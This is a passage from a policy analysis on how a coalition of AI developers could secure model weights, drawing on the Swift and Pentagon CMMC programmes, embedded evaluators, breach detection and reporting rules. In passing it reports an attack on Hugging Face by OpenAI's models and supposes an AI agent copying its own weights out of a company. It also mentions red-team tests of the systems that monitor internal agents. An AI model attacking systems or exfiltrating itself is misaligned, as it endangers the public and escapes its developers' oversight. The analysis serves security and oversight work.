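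Tiers can instead match protection to what a thief would gain. Take the earlier outsider, ten months behind the frontier, and suppose the coalition wants no attempt at theft to be worth more than half a month of progress on average. A member that is b months behind the frontier may then have a chance of losing its model of at most

p = 0.5 / (10 − b)

The rule allows the leader a 5% chance of theft, a member six months behind 12.5%, and a member nine months behind 50%. All three are then equally attractive targets for this outsider. These numbers are illustrative. The rule works less well for an outsider further behind, which gains relatively more by stealing from the laggards. Freely downloadable models limit that problem because they give such an outsider a better starting point.

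Members must also upgrade their security before their models reach the next tier. If the leaders slow to half speed and the member six months behind does not, it will be only one month behind after ten months, and its permitted risk will have fallen from 12.5% to 5.6%. If the security upgrade takes eighteen months, it has to start eight months before the slowdown. The coalition could avoid the early start by slowing that member too, or by stopping its progress at the limit of its current tier until the upgrade is finished.

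The developers would probably do better to combine a common minimum standard for secrets, accounts and suppliers with higher security tiers for the weights of more capable models. Tiers for weights alone would not be enough, because a developer with weaker models may know a training method that the leaders do not, and thieves can use its accounts or suppliers to reach the other developers.

A minimum standard can also lead developers that already exceed it to cut back to save money. The exceptions in their current safety frameworks, which refer to what rivals do, show that they have thought about this. The damage can be greater than the benefit. In the illustrative coalition with four members at a 5% risk of theft and one at 40%, the chance of at least one theft was 51%. If a new standard allows a 15% risk and all five members move to that level, the chance rises to 56%. A state that tries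 all five would be more likely to succeed than before, although a thief with a single attempt would be less likely to. To avoid raising the chance of at least one theft, the standard would have to allow a risk of no more than about 13%. A simpler safeguard is to forbid members to weaken any protection they have when they join, unless an outside assessor agrees that the replacement is at least as good.

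A common standard can also create a common flaw. If all members buy the same approved product, one hidden defect exposes them all. The SL5 draft reduces this risk on links between sites by requiring each link to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. If each device has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, again for illustration, the chance that both do is 0.25%. With two identical devices, it would stay at 5%. However, using different products makes systems more complex and therefore easier to misconfigure. A coalition could require variety for the few devices that protect everything else, and otherwise specify the result a member must achieve without naming a product. Results are harder to check than purchases, so the coalition would rely more on its assessors.

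### Who pays when a member cannot?

Strict security is much more affordable for large companies. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small trial of a highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a full-scale one. The full-scale version would cost about a third of the $1 billion that a developer must have spent on AI over three years to meet the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, but about 3% of the bill's upper threshold of $10 billion. The estimates are for a facility that runs models, so a developer that also trains them there would pay more.

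Fines also affect smaller developers more than large ones. A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, slightly more than the highest estimate of what the secure data centre would cost. That would give a smaller developer with enough money a strong reason to build one, but the largest developers might hardly notice the fine.

Small developers have reason to suspect that their bigger rivals will not object to this. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when the White House presented its August arrangement, and that smaller and open-source laboratories fear such frameworks will entrench closed models with government approval. Tiers partly address this complaint, because a small developer with a less capable model would face cheaper requirements. But they do not help a small developer that has caught up with the leaders, and weak security matters most at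 such a developer.

The other members can gain by helping to pay for the weak member's security. Suppose that an upgrade costs $300 million and is worth $100 million to the weak member and $60 million to each of the other four. The weak member will not buy it alone, although the five together value it at $340 million. If the four contribute $55 million each, the weak member pays the remaining $80 million and everyone gains. Each of the four would still prefer the other three to pay, so the contributions should be a condition of membership, perhaps in proportion to revenue. In practice, the case for a subsidy depends on how much the stronger members fear a theft, which they may be reluctant to reveal.

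The other members could offer loans, security staff or space in a data centre that already qualifies, which would be better forms of help than cash. A member that expects others to pay for its security has a reason to neglect it, and could spend the savings on more chips. Sharing space is the quickest option, but it makes members depend on the same facility.

Governments could pay part of the cost, because a theft would also harm the public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting for both government and industry. IFP's secure cluster could start with chips donated by companies. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a given security level. Money can't solve every security problem a private company faces. In *Policy on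 the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants developers to have strong security standards of their own and to work with the government to defend against major attackers.

### Does it help to expel a weak member?

Expelling a member with weak security can increase both the potential harm from theft and the competition the coalition faces, because the member keeps its models behind the same defences and no longer has to slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that the member is six months behind the leaders when the coalition expels it, and that it returns to full speed while they continue at half speed. It catches up after a year. A thief who had a 40% chance of stealing a second-rate model from it now has a 40% chance of stealing one of the best, and the coalition has a new competitor.

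Expulsion does protect anything that the others would have shared with the weak member in future, such as a model, a training method or details of their own defences. But the coalition can get this benefit without expelling anyone, by suspending the member's right to receive these things while its duties to slow down and admit inspectors continue. A suspended member may still leave, so the coalition needs to offer it a reason to stay. Subsidised security, warnings about current attacks and the prospect of holding more capable models again might be enough. AI Lab Watch mentions that strong security might also make a company the US government's favoured partner.

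Legislation would give developers less reason to leave the coalition, because a national minimum standard would still apply to them if they left. A government could also forbid a developer to train a more capable model until it met the standard. The FRONTIER Act would go some way towards this with audits and fines for large developers, whether or not they belonged to a coalition, but it would not bind a developer that moved beyond the reach of US law.

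A group of leading companies that shuts out a competitor may also break competition law. IFP wants regulators to promise that companies will not face antitrust action for sharing information about threats, particularly distillation. That promise might not cover a joint decision to deny a rival access to models or data centres. The coalition would face less legal risk if it published its criteria, let assessors with no stake in the result decide who met them, and readmitted any member that met the standard.

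## Have common security rules worked in other industries?

A security baseline protects a coalition only if its members meet it, and the weakest member is the most likely to fall short. Banks and American defence contractors have both tried to solve this problem with common rules. The rules led most of the banks to declare their level of security and a small share of the contractors to prove theirs. It is much less clear whether the rules reduced thefts.

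### How thieves used Bangladesh Bank's own systems

Swift is a cooperative of banks that runs a messaging network but moves no money itself. One bank sends another a payment order, and the second bank carries it out from an account that the first holds there. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* reports that the network has 11,000 members in 200 countries, which exchange 44 million messages a day. The system depends on each bank being able to trust that an order in another bank's name came from that bank.

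Thieves abused this trust in February 2016. They broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, watched how staff made transfers and obtained the credentials for sending payment orders. They then sent 35 orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept a dollar account. Because the orders came from the right bank through the right channel, the thieves didn't need to break into Swift's central network or the New York Fed. They also used malware to stop Bangladesh Bank's systems from recording the messages as usual, then deleted the evidence, according to the US criminal complaint described in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*.

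Fortune (2016) reported that the thieves tried to transfer $951 million. The New York Fed blocked 30 of the orders but carried out five, worth $101 million. After a printer problem led officials at Bangladesh Bank to the fraudulent messages, they sent urgent requests to stop the payments. Financial Advisor's *Printer Error Triggered Race to Halt $1B Cyber Heist* recounts that a Sri Lankan bank cancelled a $20 million payment and returned the money. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines and went to casinos, and most of it was still missing that April. About 89% of the $951 million never left the account, 2% came back and 9% was lost.

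Bangladesh Bank was a weak member of the network. An investigator said it had no firewall and connected its computers to Swift through second-hand $10 switches, according to Fortune's *How Hackers May Have Pulled Off the $81 Million Bangladesh Central Bank* (2016). Others faced blame too. Bangladeshi police said the recent installation of a new Swift settlement system might have given the thieves an opening, and a committee of the US Congress investigated the New York Fed's role. CU Times' *Hackers Steal $81 Million From New York Fed* (2016) reported that Swift soon warned its customers of a "wider and highly adaptive campaign targeting banks". A second attack had reportedly hit a bank in Vietnam.

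### Swift's Customer Security Programme

In April 2017 Swift introduced a list of security controls for customers to apply to their own systems. The 2019 version had 19 mandatory controls and 10 advisory ones, and Swift now updates the list every year. Each customer must declare each year how far it complies. The declarations go into a registry, where the banks a customer does business with can ask to see them. In Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls*, the head of the programme said that banks could use the declarations when making business decisions. Swift also reserves the right to report customers to their local regulators if they make no declaration or do not fully comply with the mandatory controls.

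At first, customers assessed themselves. Since 2021 they have had to support their declarations with an independent assessment, but Deloitte explains that this may be internal, external or a mixture, so a bank can use its own staff.

By the first deadline, at the end of 2017, 89% of Swift's customers had made the declaration. The share was 91% in 2019 and 89% in 2021. Swift reported that over 94% of those who made a declaration in 2021 also submitted an independent assessment, which works out to about 84% of all customers.

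The 89% of customers who made declarations accounted for over 99% of the network's traffic. The other 11% still matter, because a thief can send a very large order from a bank that normally sends few. If Swift still had about 11,000 members, that 11% would be some 1,200 institutions. A declaration also doesn't guarantee good security. Customers declare their level of compliance, so a bank that admits to missing several controls still counts towards the 89%.

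Swift had unusual power over its customers because a bank with international business can hardly do without the network. It has disconnected Iranian and Russian banks to comply with European Union sanctions. When a bank had poor security, Swift relied mainly on the milder threat of reporting it to a supervisor that already had legal power over it. Publicity among the bank's counterparties added commercial pressure. Swift introduced these measures at about the same time, so the compliance figures do not show how much effect each one had.

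The requirement for an independent assessment came four years later, and participation barely changed. So this doesn't seem to have driven many customers away, probably because leaving the network would have been much worse for them than an assessment.

The evidence that thefts fell is much weaker. Attestation rates measure only whether banks filed the paperwork. In February 2018, weeks after the programme's first deadline, City Union Bank in India said that hackers had sent nearly $2 million in fraudulent payment orders through its Swift connection. One case is little evidence of the overall rate, but even a clear fall in thefts since 2016 could have other causes. Banks may have become more alert after the Bangladesh theft, or thieves may have found easier money at cryptocurrency exchanges. Showing that the programme reduced thefts would require comparing losses at banks that complied with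 losses at similar banks that did not.

### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting contractors' own word

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, buys from an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 companies. Many of them hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive material, such as technical drawings, that is not secret enough to classify. Their contracts require them to protect it by meeting 110 NIST requirements. For years, the department mostly let contractors judge for themselves whether they met the requirements.

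In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. The audit covered only a small number of companies, so it showed that the problem existed but not how common it was across the industry. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the private firms that now certify contractors, says that contractors were under-reporting or misreporting their compliance and calls self-assessment "a failed methodology". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but its account of its own experience is more persuasive. When The Cyber AB assessed itself, it missed problems that a practice assessment and then government assessors revealed. It blames a conflict of interest, because security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be admitting to poor work.

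A recent legal case shows how bad a contractor's security can be. Government assessors gave LOGZONE, a company in Alabama, a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly made false claims for payment on two Navy contracts while failing to meet their security terms, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a record kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The alleged failures lasted almost four years. Prosecutors tend to pursue extreme cases, so LOGZONE is unlikely to be typical.

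The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which keeps the existing requirements but adds outside checks for some contractors. The rule creating the programme took effect in December 2024, and a second rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) the following September, put it into contracts. SecurityWeek describes the two higher levels and who was supposed to assess contractors at each.

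| CMMC level | What the contractor protects | Requirements | Who was to check | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor | No change |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited private firm, depending on the contract | The contractor, with some government-led checks |
| 3 | The same kind of information, against the most capable attackers | 110 plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

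A main contractor must also pass the requirements on to any subcontractor with which it shares protected information, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. In April 2026, L3Harris's missile business told suppliers at every tier that they must be certified if they handled such information and the main contract required certification. It asked for proof by 30 July and said it would exclude suppliers that did not qualify. Lockheed Martin used a gentler method, letting suppliers that declared a Level 2 assessment skip a separate risk survey.

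Passing security duties down to subcontractors works badly when it is unclear what needs protection. Several industry groups told the Pentagon that its officials label information inconsistently. As a result, main contractors impose the full requirements on some subcontractors that will never handle protected information. An AI coalition that sets rules for its suppliers could make the same mistake unless it specifies which code, data and documents count as algorithmic secrets.

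### The suspension of outside certification

The first phase of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required certification by an outside firm for many contracts. The Pentagon suspended it and the later phases on 13 July 2026. Self-assessments continue, contractors must still protect the information, and government assessors still inspect selected contractors.

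The Pentagon attributed the suspension to cost and a shortage of assessors. It cited Small Business Administration figures that outside certification costs a small firm about $593,800 and self-assessment about $388,600, so the suspension saves such a firm only about a third of the cost. There were roughly 100 approved assessment firms for more than 120,000 affected small businesses. Even if only a tenth of those businesses had needed outside certification, each assessment firm would have had about 120 of them to examine, besides its larger clients.

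These costs also help explain why self-declarations were unreliable. LOGZONE's settlement was smaller than the estimated cost of certification. If, for illustration, a contractor that ignored the rules had a one-in-five chance of paying such a settlement, its expected penalty would be about $100,000, much less than the estimated cost of either kind of assessment. But a contractor may also fear losing future contracts, which could cost it far more than the settlement.

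A task force spent the summer reviewing the programme and received more than 1,100 responses from industry. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that more than half of the respondents supported the pause, but many of them would have had to pay for certification. By 27 October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

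The dispute is partly about what an audit can achieve. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security". She objected that CMMC checks a contractor at one point in time, even though its systems and the threats keep changing, and that it neglects the machinery on production lines. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), Katie Arrington, one of Davies's predecessors, argued against loosening the standard. Davies has a good case for more frequent checks, but self-assessments also go out of date, and they are less reliable than outside ones.

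Contractors still faced some pressure after the suspension. The Pentagon did not tell main contractors to drop the demands they had made of their suppliers. A survey by the assessment firm Redspin also found that most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, as MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports. Redspin sells these assessments, and the companies that answer its survey are probably keener on them than most.

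The best evidence that contractors complied is the number of Level 2 certificates, which rose from 1,074 in March 2026 to about 2,000 in August. That is at most 1% of all defence contractors, though many would never have needed one. Contractors' declarations of compliance are less convincing. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the main finding of two industry surveys from August, that contractors' confidence in their compliance had grown more than their ability to prove it.

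None of these figures measures thefts. Comparing the number of breaches before and after CMMC would also mislead, because attackers now have better AI tools and contractors may report a larger share of their breaches. The phased introduction could have allowed a fairer comparison between contractors that had to get certified early and similar ones that did not, but the suspension has made that much harder.

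### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The New York Fed saved most of Bangladesh Bank's money after thieves had taken control of the bank's systems, because the Fed had to carry out each order. The Sri Lankan bank could also return a payment that had gone through. Nobody can recall a copied model, so an AI coalition needs its second check before the weights leave the building. The hardware limits on outgoing data in the proposed AI standards could be that check, provided that a thief who controls an employee's account cannot switch them off. Defence contractors are a closer comparison than banks here, since nobody can recall a stolen technical drawing either.

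The two industries also differ in who suffers from weak security. Bangladesh Bank lost its own money, which gave every other bank a strong selfish reason to improve. Much of the harm from a stolen AI model falls on people other than its developer. Swift's mix of publicity and mild threats may therefore be too weak for AI developers, even if it worked on banks.

The size of the group also matters. Swift could carry on when about a tenth of its customers made no declaration, because they sent less than 1% of the messages. In a coalition of five developers, one that refuses is a fifth of the group and may hold one of the best models. But a small coalition can be audited much more thoroughly. If a proper inspection takes ten experts six months, inspecting five developers every year would take 25 full-time experts, while inspecting 120,000 small contractors to the same depth would take 600,000.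 The shortage of assessors that helped to stop CMMC's second phase should therefore be manageable for a coalition, although it would need experts whom all the rival developers trust.

Exclusion is a much weaker threat for an AI coalition. Banks need Swift, and many defence contractors depend on the Pentagon's money, but an AI developer can train and sell models without belonging to any coalition. The Pentagon suspended its certification rule partly because the rule was driving small firms away, which suggests that even a powerful buyer hesitates to exclude suppliers it needs. A coalition of five would find it even harder to lose a member, particularly one that would then return to full speed.

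Cloud hosts and governments could supply some of the missing pressure. A cloud host could make good security a condition of renting its machines, much as L3Harris did with its suppliers, but this would have little effect on a developer such as Google that owns its data centres. Governments could require strong security in their own contracts with developers. Swift also benefited from having a regulator to report to, because bank supervisors already existed in 2017. The United States has no equivalent for frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act would create only part of one.

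An AI coalition would also have to move faster than either industry did. The Pentagon turned to private assessors in 2020, but six years later it had suspended the phase that would have required them for many contractors. Swift got declarations from most of its customers within nine months of publishing its controls, but didn't require independent assessments until 2021. In the earlier illustration, a coalition moving at half speed lost its ten-month lead after twenty months. At Swift's pace, it could collect declarations in time, but its lead would be gone more than two years before the first independent assessment was due.

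## How would members know whether another is secure or has been robbed?

A coalition of five developers could inspect every member thoroughly, but the inspections would create new security risks. To judge whether a thief could reach a model, an inspector has to learn where the weights are, who can copy them, what the logs record and which faults remain unfixed. A thief would want the same information. An inspector with a badge and an account is also one more person a thief can bribe, impersonate or hack.

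Suppose an inspection adds a 1% yearly chance of theft through the inspector. If it leads to repairs that cut a weak developer's own risk from 10% to 6%, the total risk falls to about 7%. If it cuts a strong developer's own risk from 2% to 1.5%, the total rises to about 2.5%. Intrusive checks therefore make most sense where security is weak, but the coalition does not know which developers have weak security until it has checked. It could start with checks that need little access and inspect more closely where those reveal problems.

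An inspector could use the signed records from confidential computing to verify that a machine runs approved software, without seeing the weights on it. Those records could not rule out a second copy of the weights on another machine.

### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can reveal | Who sees secrets | How a dishonest member could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Faults that the developer knows about and admits | Nobody new | It leaves faults out, or avoids looking for them |
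| Outside audit | Whether required controls exist and worked on the days examined | A few auditors, briefly | It prepares for the visit and shows only its tidiest systems |
| Embedded evaluators | How staff really work over several months | A small team, continuously | It restricts the team's access or keeps projects out of sight |
| Simulated attacks | Whether one particular team can get in | The attackers, as far as they get | It excludes its weakest systems from the test |
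| Testing by a rival | Faults that only another frontier developer might recognise | A competitor | It supplies a specially prepared system |

Banks' declarations to Swift and defence contractors' self-assessments showed that a coalition should rely little on a member's own word. Simulated attacks give much stronger evidence, at least when they succeed. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses for security and for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

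A failed attack proves less than a successful one. Suppose a coalition thinks a member is equally likely to have weak or strong defences, and the coalition's testers get through weak defences 60% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If one attack fails, there is still a 31% chance that the defences are weak. After three independent failures, the chance is 8%. Even then, the coalition has only learned how the member does against a small team working for three weeks, which is a poor guide to how it would do against a state.

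Rival developers have the right skills for such tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies later came close to a formal agreement, before the cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology, but did not complete it.

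Testing a rival's defences could expose its algorithmic secrets to the tester, whereas testing a released model requires little more access than a customer has. The tester would also gain commercially from exaggerating what it found. A coalition could use rivals' expertise more safely by having them design the tests and an independent team carry them out.

### What the developers promised and what they did

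Amodei's plan in September 2026 centred on embedded evaluators. He called them the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within a day. Anthropic offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

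The case for putting evaluators inside the company is that much of the danger arises before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Both points apply at least as well to theft, since a thief can steal a model before its release and usually gets in by exploiting people and procedures.

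Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. The METR team has six members. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

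In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other AI developers advance faster. In a coalition, those developers are the ones who need to be convinced, and they would have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

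METR has shown some willingness to disagree publicly with a developer whose claims it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI moved later and offered less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo would send six people for four months, under "scoped rules of access", to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's staff would spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an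 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but came to the same conclusion about access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that this might prevent a definite finding.

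The public knows about these limits partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work. METR negotiated a similar right to reveal when redactions affected its findings. A coalition should demand both rights, since a clean report means little if nobody knows what the evaluator couldn't examine.

Critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' employees, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges also thinks many of its staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic does pay Accenture, but Stanciuc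 (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that when it announced this, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

Gyges's point about authority matters most to a coalition. Unlike bank supervisors, evaluators whom a developer has invited in must leave when it wants them to. A law requiring embedded evaluators, like the one Amodei outlined in November, could change this. Until then, the members could agree that any member that expelled its evaluators would lose its right to hold more capable models.

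### Do the evaluators look for thieves?

The evaluators mostly examine whether models are safe, and theft by outsiders is not among their main subjects. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The three headings in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* are alignment, control of internal agents, and the acceleration of AI research.

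Checking a company's safety overlaps somewhat with checking its security. An AI agent trying to copy its own weights out of a company would have to get past some of the same defences as a human thief, and METR's exercise at Anthropic in March covered security systems as well as monitoring. Evaluators who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments could also check its security promises, which are in the same published frameworks. But a team of alignment researchers may not know how to search for a spy, and six people cannot examine everything. A coalition would probably need to add security specialists with a separate mandate.

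Security may be easier to verify than other aspects of AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits before the science can support them, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. But an inspector can test whether copying the weights requires two people's approval by trying to copy them alone. It is harder to judge whether all the controls together would stop a capable attacker.

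Anthropic noted in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A coalition would have to write its own standards and decide early whether the same organisation should work inside several members.

METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from internal AI agents with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that applies the same test to every member can compare them, so a coalition could learn which one is weakest. But the members then all rely on the same methods, and anything those methods overlook is overlooked at every member.

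METR (2026) describes two security incidents that show the danger. In March 2026, an attacker stole a digital key from a researcher's personal server and used it for three weeks to run publicly available models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. In May, hackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive results. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either case, but the most sensitive material it handles includes developers' architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

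METR tries to limit what any one leak could expose. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its answers, and that they refer to it by an animal codename. METR treats even confirming that it has no access to a model as a possible leak, because someone could work out by elimination which developer is involved.

Such secrecy can leave coalition members unaware of a shared threat. If an evaluator at one developer discovered a break-in through a supplier that also serves the other four, strict separation would prevent it from warning even its own colleagues at those companies. The members would have to agree in advance on an exception for evidence of theft and specify who may receive that evidence.

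### Thefts that nobody notices

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. In the earlier example, a coalition with a ten-month lead slows to half speed while an outsider keeps advancing at full speed. Suppose the outsider steals the coalition's best model after four months, and the coalition finds out eleven months later, which is as long as Linwei Ding spent copying Google's documents. By then the members believe they are two and a half months ahead. If the outsider could build on the stolen model at its old pace, they are actually five and a half months behind. Had they discovered the theft after three weeks, they would have been only about ten days behind.

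A year without a reported theft is weak evidence that no theft occurred. In the earlier example, four developers had a 5% yearly chance of theft and the fifth had a 40% chance. Suppose that developers notice half of all thefts by the end of the year. If none has reported a theft by then, there is still a 32% chance that at least one of them has been robbed. If they notice 90% of thefts, that chance falls to 8%. Better detection therefore lets a coalition trust its lead more, even if it prevents no thefts.

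Figures for ordinary companies sound reassuring. The security firm Mandiant, which belongs to Google, found that intruders had been inside for a median of 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024. That figure is two years old, and it may not carry over to AI developers for other reasons too:

- It covers only intrusions that somebody discovered.
- It includes many attacks by extortionists, who announce themselves because they want a ransom. A spy who steals a model wants to stay hidden.
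- Half of the intruders stayed longer than the median, and skilled state hackers are more likely to be in that half.

How much a thief can take in 11 days depends on the limits on outgoing data. Under the earlier illustrative limit of ten gigabytes a day, the thief would have copied only about 5% of a two-terabyte model by then, but could have taken the algorithmic secrets much sooner.

The misuse of METR's stolen key was large but went unnoticed for three weeks. METR gave three reasons. Its staff were used to heavy use and spurious error messages, its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit a usage limit, and nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill or spending limit alerted anyone. A frontier developer moves even more data in its normal work, which could hide a theft in the same way.

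Developers can also look for stolen copies of a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then asking suspicious rival products that question. This works only if the thief offers the model to the public and has not trained the answer away. The owner could not test a model that a state had stolen and kept for its own hacking or research.

### A rule for reporting a breach

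The existing laws and proposals that set a clear deadline allow between 72 hours and 15 days, and they mainly require developers to tell governments. A coalition also has to warn its members and decide what happens to the slowdown. An illustrative rule might work like this:

| Deadline | What the member does | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after a reasonable suspicion | Preserves its logs, stops all transfers of weights and names the kind of asset at risk | An independent breach office and the responsible government agency |
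| 72 hours | Explains how the intruder probably got in and which suppliers were involved | Other members and affected suppliers, without the victim's secrets |
| 30 days | Lets investigators examine the logs and estimate what left | Other members, as an estimate of how much lead they have lost |
| After repairs | Lets an assessor test them | The public, in a summary |

The deadline for reporting a theft should run from the time a member first suspects one, because proof may never come. If investigators find that an intruder could reach the weights and that the logs for those days are missing, the coalition should treat the model as stolen. Otherwise a member could avoid reporting a theft by keeping poor records. Members could prevent this by sending copies of their logs to a system that their own administrators cannot alter.

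Early warnings would probably have to go out before the victim understood the attack. METR learned of the campaign against it in May from a tip-off, and shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. In the March case, it alerted the AI company concerned once it recognised that its key had been misused, but it did not publish an account of either incident until 31 August. That order seems sensible, because other possible victims need to know within hours, while a public announcement can wait until the attackers have lost access.

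The hardest decision after a theft is whether to continue the slowdown. If a capable rival has the coalition's best model, members will want to return to full speed. But if they do so before fixing the weakness that allowed the theft, the same thief may steal their next, better model. The loss also depends on who has the model. A criminal group with a few hundred chips can do great damage with it but cannot use it to overtake anyone, while a state with large data centres might be able to.

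A coalition could keep its limits in place for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while the victim repairs its defences and the breach office estimates the remaining lead. The members would lift the limits only if that estimate fell below a level they had chosen beforehand. If any theft ended the arrangement automatically, an outsider could destroy it with one successful attack on the weakest member.

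### Reasons to hide a theft, or to invent one

A developer that reports a theft may lose customers, face lawsuits and forfeit its right to hold better models. If it stays silent, the other members may never find out. Companies do sometimes keep quiet, as OpenAI did when it decided not to tell the public or the FBI about the theft of design details in 2023.

The size of the penalty needed to make honesty pay is easy to estimate. Let R be the cost of reporting a theft, d the chance that a hidden theft comes out anyway, and F the extra penalty for having hidden it. A member that hides the theft expects to pay d(R + F), so reporting is cheaper when

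F > R(1 − d) / d

If reporting costs 100 and hidden thefts are discovered 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 400. If they are discovered half the time, a penalty of just over 100 is enough. The coalition can also lower the cost of reporting by letting prompt reporters keep their membership and helping them with repairs. If that reduces the cost to 40, the penalty needed at a 20% chance of discovery falls from 400 to 160. These numbers are illustrative, but leniency and better detection seem more practical than enormous fines.

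Embedded evaluators could make discovery more likely because they can talk to employees. OpenAI's staff knew about that theft, so an evaluator inside the company in 2023 might have learned of it from them and reported it, if the company had allowed such conversations and the evaluator had been free to report them.

Some members may instead be tempted to report a breach that never happened. A developer that regrets joining could announce that a foreign government has stolen its model and that the slowdown no longer makes sense. It could also accuse a competitor of a breach to make that competitor stop work during the investigation. The breach office should therefore check the logs itself before anyone changes pace. A member that reports a theft should also have to suspend its own most sensitive work until it has made repairs, which would discourage false reports. The coalition would have to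 set this requirement carefully, since it adds to R and so discourages honest reports as well.

### What competition law allows

Some of the exchanges described here could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that some legal experts think a coordinated pause across the industry could count as an illegal restriction of output.

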